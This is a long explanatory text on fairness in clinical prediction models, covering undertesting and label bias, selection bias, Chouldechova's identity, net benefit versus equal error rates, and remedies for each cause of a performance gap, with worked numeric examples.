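The size of the gap that remains after correcting for differences between groups is more useful for explaining a performance gap than evidence that the groups' distributions differ. Glocker and colleagues reported the gap before and after their correction, and the APACHE IV analysis made a similar comparison for prevalence. The studies by Movva, Singh and Schrouff and their colleagues established only that the distributions differed, so they don't show how many points of any gap came from prevalence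 and how many from the patients' ages or illnesses. In MIMIC-CXR, differences in age and disease accounted for about five of the six points of the "no finding" gap, even though the data fit neither pure label shift nor pure covariate shift. The same correction left the sensitivity gap for pleural effusion unchanged, with the same model and scans from the same hospital.

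## When the recorded outcomes or the sample are skewed

Glocker and colleagues' resampling, like every weighting described so far, assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct and that each dataset is a fair sample of its groups. Both assumptions are often wrong for hospital data. Untested patients are usually recorded as healthy, an outcome such as spending may be used as a proxy for illness, and people who never reach the hospital don't appear at all. Any of these problems can create or hide a performance gap, and weights calculated from the same data can make the error worse.

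### Cases that nobody recorded

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients. In both groups the true prevalence is 20%, the model's sensitivity is 70% and its specificity is 90%, so its accuracy is 86% in each. But hospital staff recorded only 100 of group B's 200 cases, so the other 100 patients appear in the data as healthy.

The table shows what an analyst would measure under two assumptions about the missed cases. Under the first, staff missed a random half of all cases. Under the second, they mostly missed patients with mild signs, whom the model also scored low, so they recorded 90 of the 140 cases that the model flagged and 10 of the 60 that it did not.

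| Measured on the recorded outcomes | Group A, no cases missed | Group B, random half missed | Group B, mostly low-scoring cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 83.3% | 85.6% |
| PPV | 64% | 32% | 41% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 82.0% | 86.0% |
| Accuracy after reweighting to 20% | 86.0% | 80.7% | 86.4% |

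When staff miss a random half of the cases in group B, 70 of the missed patients were correctly flagged but count as false alarms, and 30 were not flagged and count as correct. Measured accuracy falls by 40 patients in 1,000, or 4 points. Prevalence reweighting splits this gap into +1.3 points for prevalence and a residual of −5.3. The analyst would report that the model works worse in group B and that the group's low prevalence had hidden part of the problem, although the model works equally well in both groups.

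Weighting by inputs also gives a wrong answer. If the groups have the same mix of inputs, every weight is equal, so the whole 4-point gap falls in the P(Y | X) term and would look like outcome shift.

When staff mostly miss low-scoring cases, the accuracy gap disappears and group B has the better sensitivity and AUC. Recorded prevalence is 10% in both versions, so an analyst can't tell from a low recorded prevalence which way the metrics are wrong.

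Missing the same share of cases in both groups can still distort the comparison. Suppose the true prevalence is 20% in group A and 5% in group B, the true sensitivity and specificity are as above, and staff record a random half of the cases in each group. Recorded specificity is then 83.3% in group A and 88.5% in group B, because group A has more missed cases among its apparently healthy patients. After weighting to group A's recorded prevalence of 10%, accuracy is 82.0% in group A and 86.6% in group B. The missed cases create the remaining gap of 4.6 points. Covariate shift would still hold, since patients with the same inputs would still have equal recorded risks after every patient's risk is halved.

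### How uneven the records are

*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes how such errors arise when developers define an outcome by a laboratory result and label untested patients negative, as many do, including in many models that predict sepsis. The paper uses "disparate censorship" for any difference in testing rates between groups, and "undertesting" for a difference between patients of equal risk in different groups. A sicker group can therefore be undertested even when it is tested at the same rate as a healthier one.

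In MIMIC-IV, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens found that Black patients were less likely than white patients to receive a test wherever the rates differed significantly, but they did not adjust for age or illness. In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) compared emergency visits in Boston and Michigan after matching Black and white patients on age, sex, main complaint and triage score. In Boston, matching reduced the gap in blood count testing from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. White patients still received more blood cultures (10.3% against 9.5%), but Black patients received more troponin tests, which detect heart damage (19.3% against 17.2%).

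Differences of this size would have little effect on a model's accuracy. If 8% fewer blood cultures meant 8% fewer recorded infections, the gap in the example would be about 0.6 points instead of 4. Matching on triage score could hide some unequal treatment, because nurses may score patients differently by race, but the results were similar without this matching.

A diagnosis may be missing from a patient's record because the patient was never tested, or because a doctor saw an abnormal result and didn't record a diagnosis. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) measured the combined effect in UK Biobank, which took blood from every participant on enrolment, whether or not a doctor wanted a test. Among 186,449 participants, 19% of those with blood sugar in the diabetes range had no record of diabetes. The figure was 32% for chronic kidney disease and 62% for anaemia,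 so records could plausibly miss half the cases of a disease.

Anaemia was recorded more completely for non-white participants than for white participants, the reverse of what an analyst might expect. Among participants whose blood results were in the anaemia range, 57% of non-white and 36% of white participants already had anaemia on record. If the two groups had the same true rate of anaemia, its recorded prevalence would therefore be 1.6 times as high in non-white participants. Part of the difference in recording may come from inherited blood disorders, which count as anaemia in the records and are more common in non-white participants.

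Recording also depended on how ill people were. Among participants with unrecorded anaemia, doctors recorded the condition within five years for 23% of the mildest cases and 54% of the most severe. The assumption that staff miss a random half is therefore the less realistic of the table's two assumptions. A single blood test also overstates the number of missed cases. Among people who still had no record when retested, only 26% of those with earlier anaemia-range results were still in that range.

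### Training on the same records

Errors in recorded outcomes affect the model as well as its evaluation. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens prove that if two groups have the same distribution of inputs and the same risk at each input, undertesting one group produces no gap in AUC measured against true outcomes. A group-blind model can't tell the groups apart, so it underestimates risk equally in both. An evaluation on the recorded outcomes would still show a gap.

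Undertesting can create a true performance gap when the groups' inputs differ. In simulations where one group had higher-risk inputs, undertesting that group steadily widened the AUC gap, while undertesting the lower-risk group never produced a gap above 0.01. The higher-risk group contains most of the cases, so undertesting it removes more of the cases the model could learn from. These simulations assume that the inputs determine the outcome exactly, which is rarely true in medicine, so the direction of the effect is more useful than its size.

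Jones and Glocker found a similar pattern in medical images. They relabelled 25% of one group's diseased patients as healthy in the training data and tested the models on correct labels. Accuracy did not fall significantly when a classifier could not easily tell the groups apart (AUC below 0.9). When the groups were easier to tell apart, accuracy fell mostly in the mislabelled group, because the model could learn a separate, wrong rule for it.

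Giving the model group membership has the same effect. Suppose the model's only input is the finding that triggers its flags, and the hospital retrains it on the recorded outcomes with group as a second input. Group B patients with the finding have a recorded risk of 32%, so with a 50% threshold the new model flags nobody in group B. Its accuracy in that group rises from 82% to 90% on the recorded outcomes, but its true accuracy falls from 86% to 80%. The new scores also satisfy sufficiency on the recorded outcomes.

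Choosing a threshold on skewed data can also lower a model's sensitivity for a patient group. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (Stanley, Mehta and Roschewitz, 2025) simulated mislabelling of mammograms. When the mislabelling affected a majority group that the model could easily distinguish, the model's sensitivity for that group was 0.898 with a threshold chosen on correctly labelled data and 0.518 with one chosen on mislabelled data.

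A measured gap can shrink while the true gap grows. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports tests of models that outline regions of an image. On a set of face photographs, raising the share of corrupted labels from 50% to 75% reduced the measured gap from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%. A hospital that tuned its model to close the measured gap could make the true gap larger.

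### Outcomes that stand in for something else

A recorded diagnosis is a proxy for what the hospital wants to know, and health spending is a cruder one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that selects patients with complex needs for extra help. The algorithm predicted the cost of care rather than illness. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because unequal access to care means less is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Removing this disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

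Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, define when a proxy for the true outcome is biased. If the true outcome causes the proxy, as illness causes spending, the proxy is unbiased when patients with the same true outcome have the same distribution of the proxy in every group. If the proxy causes the true outcome, it is unbiased when patients with the same proxy value go on to have the true outcome equally often in every group. Undertesting one group makes a recorded diagnosis a biased proxy by this definition, because patients with the same disease have different chances of being diagnosed depending on their group.

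They tested the consequences on a synthetic copy of the insurance data, covering 48,784 patient-years. At the same score from a group-blind model trained on cost, white patients had higher costs and Black patients had more chronic conditions. Judged on cost alone, this model violates sufficiency because it overestimates Black patients' costs. Adding race as an input, the usual remedy, made average costs equal at the 55th percentile of scores, where patients become eligible for consideration, but it widened the gap in chronic conditions.

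A decomposition of the cost model's performance gap would correctly find outcome shift, because patients with the same inputs do cost different amounts depending on race. But this difference in cost doesn't show whether they need different amounts of care. The same shift in illness would be a reason to include group membership as a model input, whereas a shift in spending is a reason to leave it out.

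Mhasawade and colleagues could detect the biased proxy only because they had a second proxy, the number of chronic conditions, which they assumed to be unbiased. They say it is unclear how to identify a biased proxy without an unbiased one. Their assumption is open to doubt, since a chronic condition usually counts only after a doctor has diagnosed it. If doctors diagnose Black patients less often, the true gap in need is larger than the measured gap.

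### Who enters the dataset

Even perfectly recorded outcomes can mislead if the patients in the dataset are not representative of their groups. In the matched emergency visits, the Boston hospital admitted 37.7% of white patients and 35.0% of Black patients. A dataset of inpatients leaves out everyone the hospital sent home, so it would leave out a larger share of Black patients than of white patients.

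Pfohl and colleagues work out when the best possible model for the sample remains reliable in the whole population. This depends on what influences a person's chance of entering the sample. The table applies to a group-aware model.

| Chance of entering the sample depends on | Calibrated for each group in the population | Sufficiency in the population |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, group, or both | Yes | Yes |
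| Outcome only | No | Yes |
| Outcome together with inputs or group | No | No |

Selection on inputs or group changes the mix of patients but not the risk of a given patient. Selection on the outcome changes the recorded risk. If the sample includes a share s₁ of people with the outcome and s₀ of people without it, Bayes' rule gives

odds in the sample = (s₁ / s₀) × odds in the population

Pfohl and colleagues checked the theory by simulation. In one version, the sample included 80% of people with the outcome and 40% of those without it. This doubles everyone's predicted odds, so a person with a true risk of 50% gets a score of 67%, whatever their group. In another version, the sample included 80% of people without the outcome in both groups, but 50% of people with the outcome in one group and 25% in the other. Two people with the same true risk of 50%, one from each group, then get scores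 of 38% and 24%. The model looks calibrated in the sample, so checking it there would not reveal the error.

Cases that are absent from the data affect attribution differently from cases recorded as healthy. Suppose 100 of group B's 200 cases never reach the hospital. The dataset then has 900 patients and a prevalence of 11.1%. If the absent cases are a random half, sensitivity stays at 70% and specificity at 90%, and accuracy is 87.8%. Reweighting to a prevalence of 20% gives the correct accuracy of 86.0% and a residual gap of zero. The analyst would still be wrong to report that the disease is rarer in group B.

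Selection rarely depends on the recorded inputs alone. Doctors admit patients partly on signs that the record leaves out, such as how ill a person looks, and those signs also predict the outcome. Admission then depends on the outcome even among patients with the same inputs, which is the worst case in the table. Selection on inputs alone can also change AUC and sensitivity, because it creates covariate shift between the sample and the population.

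*Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) found that one of its models was less sensitive to cancer in Black trial participants, even after controlling for hypertension and smoking. The researchers called this gap unfair because no confounder explained it. They also note that the trial's entry criteria may have missed potential Black participants. Controlling for the characteristics of people in the trial can't show how the model would perform for people outside it.

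### Outcomes seen only for tested patients

An analyst who knows which patients were tested can avoid counting the others as healthy. One option is to weight each tested patient by one over the probability that patients with similar inputs are tested. Suppose the model flags 140 of the 200 true cases in group B, and doctors test 75% of flagged patients and 25% of the others. The tested patients then include 105 flagged cases and 15 unflagged ones, so sensitivity appears to be 87.5%. Weighting flagged patients by 1.33 and unflagged patients by 4 restores the counts to 140 and 60 and the sensitivity to the true 70%.

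Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine these weights with covariate shift weights, in order to predict a model's performance at a new hospital that has recorded inputs but no outcomes. The expected loss at the new hospital is the average, over the old hospital's patients, of

[p_new(x) / p_old(x)] × [D / π(x)] × loss

Here D is 1 for tested patients and 0 for others, π(x) is the chance that a patient with inputs x is tested, and p_new(x) / p_old(x) is how common those inputs are at the new hospital relative to the old one. Their estimator also fits a model that predicts the loss from the inputs, and uses the weighted data to correct that model's errors. Small mistakes in the weights or the loss model then matter much less than they would if either were used alone. An analyst comparing two groups at one hospital could apply the testing weights within each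 group and then divide the gap as before.

They tested the method on four hospitals in eICU, using real patient data but simulating the outcomes so that they knew the true answer. In the simulation, older patients were at higher risk and less likely to have a recorded outcome. Across the three hospitals whose patients differed from those at the original hospital, the combined estimator had the least bias, and methods that corrected only for testing or only for covariate shift had more. With real laboratory outcomes, correcting for testing alone gave a noticeably lower error estimate than the combined method for some tests and hospitals. Nobody knows which estimate is right in those cases, because the untested patients have no results.

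The method assumes that testing depends only on recorded inputs, that every kind of patient has some chance of being tested, that the two hospitals see overlapping kinds of patients, and that patients with the same inputs have the same risk at both hospitals. An analyst can't check from the data whether testing depended on something unrecorded. When Ulichney and Coston simulated a hidden factor that affected both testing and the outcome, every estimator became biased, and all of them failed when the violations were large. Doctors order tests because a patient worries them, so such hidden factors are normal in hospitals.

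### Checking the record

The most direct way to check for missed cases is to test everyone, or a random sample of each group, as UK Biobank did. The outcome used to judge models can reverse a comparison between them. Jeong and colleagues compared a model trained on the enrolment blood tests with one trained on diagnoses from the next five years. The blood-test model's AUC for anaemia was 0.08 higher when judged by haemoglobin at enrolment but 0.06 lower when judged by later diagnoses. Uniform tests are also imperfect, because blood sugar readings of the kind used to diagnose diabetes may run higher in South Asian and Black people at the same underlying sugar level.

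Chart review, in which clinicians read patients' full notes, costs less than new tests but is still too expensive for a whole database. Reviewing a sample can be enough. In the example where staff missed a random half, group B has 150 flagged patients recorded as healthy, of whom 70 are missed cases, while group A has 80 such patients, none of them missed cases. Reading 50 of these charts from each group would turn up about 23 cases in group B and none in group A. The reviewers should also read some unflagged patients' charts to find cases that both the staff and the model missed. Chart review fails for patients whom nobody examined, because their notes contain no evidence to review.

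If a disease gets worse over time and doctors diagnose one group's patients at a later stage, they are probably missing early cases in that group. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses severity at diagnosis to correct for these missed cases. The method treats the true stage as hidden, estimates how often each group gets tested at each stage, and fills in the diagnoses that the less-tested group would have had at the other group's testing rate.

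In simulations, a standard model's ratio of observed to expected cases in the undertested group was 1.34, and the correction brought it to 1.02. In UK health records on kidney disease, people with diabetes had about ten times the odds of a urine test within six months compared with people without diabetes. The correction lowered the ratio for people without diabetes from 1.55 to 1.01. Because the diagnoses that the correction fills in can't be observed, that result depends on the method's assumptions, including that the disease progresses equally fast in both groups and that doctors catch late-stage disease equally often. If the disease progresses faster in one group, its patients will also tend to have later-stage disease at diagnosis, which can look like undertesting.

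Death is the clearest example of an outcome that doesn't depend on a test, so undertesting is unlikely to explain why APACHE over-predicted deaths more for Black patients in eICU. But in-hospital death leaves out patients who die soon after discharge, and the comparison covers only patients admitted to intensive care. Changing the outcome from a diagnosis to death also changes the question, because a model can predict death equally well in two groups and still miss more treatable disease in one of them.

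## What an explained gap says about fairness

When Glocker and colleagues resampled the MIMIC-CXR test set, five of the six points of the "no finding" gap between Black and white patients disappeared. A hospital with a result like that could easily conclude that its model is fair to both groups. If the explanation is prevalence, the reasoning has four steps:

1. The outcome is more common in one group, and the records measure it correctly.
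2. The difference in prevalence accounts for the performance gap.
3. No model could avoid a gap that comes from prevalence.
4. A gap that no model could avoid is not unfair.

Hospital records are often wrong about the outcome, and the share of a gap that prevalence explains depends on the reference prevalence and on whether label shift holds. Even if the records are right and prevalence explains the gap, a conclusion about fairness still depends on which gaps a model could avoid and on what makes a gap unfair.

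### Why some gap is unavoidable

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an identity for scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and it holds for any yes-or-no prediction. Among N patients, with π again for prevalence and FPR for the false positive rate, the model flags π × N × sensitivity patients who have the outcome and (1 − π) × N × FPR patients who don't. Dividing the true positives by the false positives gives the odds that a flagged patient has the outcome:

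PPV / (1 − PPV) = [π / (1 − π)] × [sensitivity / FPR]

Solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × sensitivity

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, with prevalences of 20% and 5%, and a hospital wants a PPV of 50% and a sensitivity of 70% in both. In group A, a model that meets these targets detects 140 of the 200 cases and wrongly flags 140 of the 800 other patients, a false positive rate of 17.5%. In group B, it detects 35 of the 50 cases and wrongly flags 35 of the 950 other patients, a rate of 3.7%. Equalizing the two rates would require changing PPV or sensitivity in at least one group.

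Chouldechova points out that developers can choose which of the three quantities differs. The table shows one example of each choice, with group A's figure first.

| Equal in both groups | Sensitivity | False positive rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and sensitivity | 70% and 70% | 17.5% and 3.7% | 50% and 50% |
| PPV and false positive rate | 15% and 70% | 3.7% and 3.7% | 50% and 50% |
| Sensitivity and false positive rate | 70% and 70% | 10% and 10% | 64% and 27% |

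Equal PPV and equal sensitivity here would mean that the model works much better in group B. In that group it flags cases at 19 times the rate it flags healthy patients, compared with only 4 times in group A.

Chouldechova used the identity to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial reoffending score. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the Florida data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the odds of reoffending were 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. With equal PPV and sensitivity, their false positive rate would also be 1.63 times as high. The rest of the gap comes mainly from the score's higher sensitivity for Black defendants.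 To equalise the false positive rates without changing PPV, the score would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

The identity therefore makes a gap in at least one of the three metrics unavoidable, but it doesn't determine which one. Suppose a group-aware model gives patients with a clinical finding a score of 64% in group A and 27% in group B, and gives everyone else a score below 8%. These scores can be calibrated in both groups while a 20% threshold flags the same share of cases and the same share of healthy patients in each. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. When prevalence differs, calibration generally conflicts with separation of the full range of scores, but not necessarily with equal error rates at one threshold.

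When prevalence differs between patient groups, some performance gap is unavoidable, but the model and the threshold determine which metrics it appears in. A hospital that says prevalence made a gap in sensitivity unavoidable is therefore usually wrong.

### Harm that the explanation leaves in place

A model can still harm patients when its performance gap has been explained. In the earlier label shift example, each group has 1,500 patients, and prevalence is 20% in group A and 10% in group B. A group-blind model built on all 3,000 patients assigns a 41% risk to everyone with the finding, because 360 of the 870 patients with the finding have the outcome. Their true risk is 50% in group A and 31% in group B.

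This model has a sensitivity and specificity of 80% in both groups. The 19-point PPV gap disappears after prevalence reweighting, so an analyst would call it fully explained. But suppose treatment does more good than harm only for patients whose risk is above 35%. Doctors who trust the model will treat all 390 patients in group B who have the finding, even though their risk is below 35%.

In a net benefit calculation with a 35% threshold, each needless treatment cancels 0.54 (35/65) of a correctly treated case. By this measure, group A gains the equivalent of 111 correctly treated cases and group B loses the equivalent of 25. If doctors would otherwise have treated nobody, group B would be better off without the model.

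A group-aware model would give the correct risks, and doctors would treat only the patients in group A. In group B, net benefit would rise from −25 to 0, but sensitivity would fall from 80% to 0%. An auditor who looked only at sensitivity would conclude that the change had made the model far less fair.

In the covariate shift version of group B, the harm is different. Every predicted risk is correct, but the model misses 80 of group B's 150 cases, compared with 60 of group A's 300. Weighting by the finding explains the whole gap, yet a person with the disease in group B is more than twice as likely to go undetected as one in group A.

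A defender of the model can argue that doctors treat patients with the same risk in the same way, and that nobody can tell in advance which low-risk patients are ill. This is a good defence of the doctors' decisions, but a weaker one of the hospital's choice to rely on a finding that appears in 80% of group A's cases and 47% of group B's.

### The case for calibration and a shared threshold

*Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that developers should aim for the greatest benefit to each group rather than equal metrics. A doctor should treat a patient when the expected benefit at that patient's risk exceeds the expected harm. If the scores are calibrated in every group, and patients at equal risk have the same expected benefit and harm from treatment whatever their group, the same threshold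 is best for everyone. Equalizing error rates then means moving a group's threshold, distorting its scores or making the model rank patients less well, and each usually lowers the benefit for somebody.

They tested this on a large US insurance claims database, with models that predict a heart attack, stroke or fatal coronary heart disease within ten years. Doctors use such predictions to decide whether to prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol, and US guidelines set thresholds at 7.5% and 20%. The researchers assumed that statins cut a patient's risk by 27.5%, whatever the starting risk, which is about 2.1 percentage points for a patient at 7.5%. Starting treatment at that threshold implies that the burden of taking statins is about as bad as 2.1 extra percentage points of risk.

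The model trained on all patients without a fairness constraint had its highest sensitivity and false positive rate for Black patients and its lowest for Asian patients, in line with how common the disease was in each group. The researchers then trained models with increasingly strong penalties on differences in error rates. A strong penalty equalised the error rates but lowered net benefit in every racial and ethnic group. Most of this loss came from miscalibration. Adjusting the thresholds recovered most of the lost net benefit but brought back the gaps in error rates.

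Other methods, which penalised differences in AUC or log loss or focused on the worst-performing group, did no better. Some improved net benefit slightly by improving calibration, but once the researchers adjusted each group's threshold for miscalibration, no method beat the ordinary model in any group. A very weak penalty on error rates also improved calibration, which suggests that developers shouldn't assume an ordinary model is well calibrated.

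This is good evidence against error-rate constraints for decisions like prescribing statins. It rests on assumptions that the researchers state openly:

- **Recorded outcomes are equally accurate in every group.** Undertesting one group breaks this assumption.
- **Treatment works equally well at the same risk.** If statins cut risk by only 20% in one group, the threshold equivalent to 7.5% would be 10.3% for that group.
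- **The hospital can treat everyone above the threshold.** Many programmes have a fixed number of places.
- **The model fits every group well.** Calibration alone does not guarantee this.

The answer changes most when treatment places are limited. Take the label shift example again, with the correct risks of 50% and 31% for patients with the finding. Suppose treatment is worthwhile for all 870 of them, but the hospital has only 500 places. If it treats the highest-risk patients first, it treats all 480 patients in group A and 20 in group B, and reaches about 246 cases. Sensitivity is 80% in group A and 4% in group B. Giving each group 250 places reaches about 202 cases, with sensitivities of 42% and 51%. Calibration doesn't determine whether the more even split is worth leaving 44 more cases untreated.

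*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes comparing each group's net benefit before and after a hospital introduces a model. That comparison would reveal the harm to group B in the label shift example, which sensitivity and specificity do not show. When places are limited, the paper suggests plotting the thresholds for which no alternative would increase both the total benefit and the benefit to the group that benefits least. The hospital can then choose among them.

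Favouring the group with the smallest net benefit can be a mistake, though, because a group with few cases has a small net benefit even under a perfect model. In the example, this rule would favour group B, the healthier group. The change in net benefit, or net benefit as a share of what a perfect model would achieve, seems a better guide.

### The case for equal error rates

Clinical researchers more often define fairness as equal error rates. According to *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, the most common definitions are equal sensitivity, or equal sensitivity and specificity together. The review describes choosing a metric as a policy decision, because the trade-offs in critical-care triage differ from those in screening.

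The main argument for equal error rates is that errors harm people whatever their score. Chouldechova shows this with a sentencing rule that gives high-risk defendants a longer sentence. Among people who would not have reoffended, the gap in average sentence between two groups equals the difference between the long and short sentences multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. Similarly, if a clinical model's flags led to biopsies, and the model had a PPV of 50% and a sensitivity of 70% in both groups, 17.5% of healthy patients in group A would have a needless biopsy, compared with 3.7% in group B.

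Someone who prefers calibration can answer that, in both groups, half of the people who have a biopsy turn out to be ill. Both descriptions are accurate, and the disagreement is over whether to compare the groups' healthy patients or their flagged patients. A healthy patient can rightly complain about a needless biopsy, but doctors can act only on what they know when they decide.

The right fairness measure also depends on how the score is used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may suit a screening test that leads to a second look, while calibration suits a clinical score that a doctor reads with one threshold. For a similar reason, Neher and Wolfson chose calibration within groups for their heart attack models.

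In screening, maximizing net benefit already addresses part of the concern about unequal sensitivity. If a false alarm only leads to an inexpensive second test, the best threshold might be 3%, so a false alarm counts about 1/32 as much as a caught case. The best policy will then flag many people in every group and miss few cases in any of them. Sensitivity won't necessarily be equal, but the remaining gap will often be small. The dispute over whether to equalize sensitivity is hardest when false alarms and missed cases are both serious, as with biopsies or places in intensive care.

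When a score guides treatment at a known threshold, the evidence favours making accurate risk estimates for each group the first priority. A sensitivity gap is still worth reporting because it shows where the model lacks information about one group's cases.

### When one group's prevalence changes

Prevalence can also change after a hospital starts using a model. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, consider a disease that becomes more common in one group, while patients with the disease and patients without it look the same as before. This is label shift over time within a group. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same if the model and thresholds do, so error rates that were equal across groups remain equal.

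Equal PPVs usually become unequal when prevalence changes. In the first row of the table, both groups have a PPV of 50%. If group B's prevalence rises from 5% to 10%, its PPV rises to 68% while group A's stays at 50%. By Chouldechova's identity, equal PPVs stay equal only if the prevalence odds change by the same factor in both groups. A score that was calibrated in group B would now be too low for everyone in that group.

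Demographic parity, which means the model flags the same share of each group, is also sensitive to changes in prevalence. In Asiaee and Aryan's simulations, the gap in error rates stayed near 3 percentage points as prevalence changed, while the gap in the share flagged grew from almost nothing to over 20 points. Their correction estimates each group's new prevalence without new outcome data, then adjusts the scores and thresholds. In one test, it cut the gap in the share flagged from 10.6 points to 2.0 but raised the gap in error rates from 2.9 points to about 15.

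Parikh and colleagues found the same pattern in trained models. They built models whose internal features matched across groups among people with the same outcome, then tested them on data with a growing difference in prevalence between the groups. The gap in error rates stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03, while the gap in the share of people flagged rose from 0.01 to 0.32.

Asiaee and Aryan regard this stability as a reason to prefer equal error rates where prevalence is likely to change. That reason is weaker than it looks, because a hospital should update its scores for the new prevalence. If it does so and keeps a treatment threshold of 35%, it will flag different patients and the error rates will change. If it doesn't, the error rates will stay equal but doctors will see incorrect risks. The stability also depends on the cases looking the same as before, which they may not if the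 group has grown older.

### Where the prevalence comes from

The argument so far has treated prevalence as a fact about the patients. Pfohl and colleagues point out that social conditions affect groups differently and so contribute to the health differences in the data. In their sense, a gap is explained if it closes in a hypothetical population where the groups are alike on some variable. This does not show why the groups differ on that variable in the real population.

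Suppose group A has a prevalence of 20% and group B has 5% because people in group A can't get their blood pressure treated. Group A then has 150 more cases per 1,000 patients, and a model with a sensitivity of 70% in both groups misses 45 of them. An analyst could truthfully report that sensitivity is equal and that prevalence explains the PPV gap, but those 45 people would still be ill and undetected because of unequal care.

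The model did not cause this, and changing it would not prevent the illness. Whether using it makes the injustice worse depends on what a high score leads to. If high scores bring extra help, a calibrated model directs more help to the group with more illness. If high scores count against patients, as they could when hospitals rationed ventilators by predicted survival, accurate scores lead hospitals to withhold resources from people whose risk is high partly because of poor care. Chouldechova makes a similar distinction between scores that lead to longer criminal sentences and scores that direct people to support.

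Pfohl and colleagues say that fairness depends on how a policy that uses a model affects people, and is not an inherent property of the model. They limit their analysis to cases where accurate prediction for every group serves the goal. That is reasonable when the benefit of treatment rises with risk and there is enough treatment for everyone who needs it. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues warn that statistical tests of fairness generally ignore the structural racism and economic inequality that produce differences in health. Asiaee and Aryan write that practitioners "should not use prevalence-shift explanations to dismiss legitimate fairness concerns" that have other sources.

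Dropping the explanation altogether would also be a mistake. If a PPV gap comes entirely from unequal blood pressure care, retraining the model will not help patients. In that case, "explained by prevalence" means that the remedy lies mostly outside the model.

### Remedies for each cause

The right remedy depends on the cause, which is the best practical reason to divide a gap at all.

| Cause of the gap | Remedy | Drawback |
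|---|---|---|
| Label shift with a group-blind model | Correct each group's scores for its prevalence, or add group membership as an input | Error rates at a fixed threshold may move apart |
| Outcome shift or presentation shift | Record the missing information, or add group membership until that is possible | Group membership stands in for an unknown cause |
| Covariate shift with a well-fitted model | Record new predictors, or leave the model alone | The gap stays until there is new information |
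| Poor fit in one group | Add data, use a more flexible model or train a separate one | Added data can make a group's results worse |
| Faulty outcome records | Correct the records first | Any other remedy may increase the error |

For label shift, the Bayes correction described earlier adds the same constant to the log odds of every patient in a group. In a logistic regression, this means giving each group its own intercept. In the label shift example, the model was fitted to data with a prevalence of 15%. Correcting the 41% score for group A's prevalence of 20% gives 50%, and correcting it for group B's prevalence of 10% gives 31%, which are the true risks.

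When the inputs relate to risk differently in each group, as Movva and colleagues found in emergency visits, a new intercept is not enough. The model also needs to let the effects of other inputs vary with group membership. In simulations by Pfohl and colleagues, adding group membership improved net benefit in much the same cases as log loss, but it did not reliably improve sensitivity and specificity, and when one rose, the other often fell.

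*Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* notes that many clinical algorithms ignore income, education, employment, housing and access to care. If these factors explain why patients with the same recorded data have different risks, recording them and adding them as predictors could remove the need for race as an input. Adding education helped Cai and colleagues' employment model, but it is still an open question whether social data would close gaps in clinical models.

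More data should help when a model fits a small group badly. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested this in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, using intensive care records from 12 hospitals in the eICU database. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 more from either the same hospital or another, and measured how accuracy changed for each racial group.

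The results varied by hospital and patient group. At one hospital, adding data from any source improved accuracy for white and Black patients but lowered it for patients in the "other" category. At another, accuracy improved for white patients but sometimes fell considerably for Black patients, even when the extra data came from the same hospital. Choosing sources with more patients from the target group did not reliably help, nor did choosing sources with similar patients.

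The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst added source. The second figure in each cell is the change after the researchers also recalibrated the model.

| Added source | Black patients | Other patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2, then +3.4 | +6.1, then +8.7 | +2.3, then +2.8 |
| Median | +0.6, then +1.5 | +1.2, then +0.1 | +0.7, then +2.2 |
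| Worst | −4.1, then −5.9 | −3.4, then −13.0 | −3.4, then +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that combining added data with recalibration gives the best results and limits the worst ones. Their table supports this only for white patients. For the other two groups, recalibration made the worst case worse. They fitted the recalibration on 200 patients drawn from the same mix of hospitals as the training data, so it may have suited that mix better than it suited the hospital where they tested the model.

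The best and worst sources are also identified only after testing, and chance widens the gap between them. One hospital had 41 Black patients among 2,762, so a test set of 400 would include about six. One more correct prediction would raise accuracy for that group by about 17 points.

Their most useful finding is that added data tended to help minority groups when it brought the share of patients the model flags closer to the share who have the outcome. Accuracy can't exceed 100% minus the difference between these shares. If a model flags 20% of a group and 10% of the group has the outcome, at least 10% of its predictions must be wrong. This suggests checking each group's predicted rate against its prevalence before collecting more records, though a small difference doesn't guarantee good accuracy, because misses and false alarms can cancel out.

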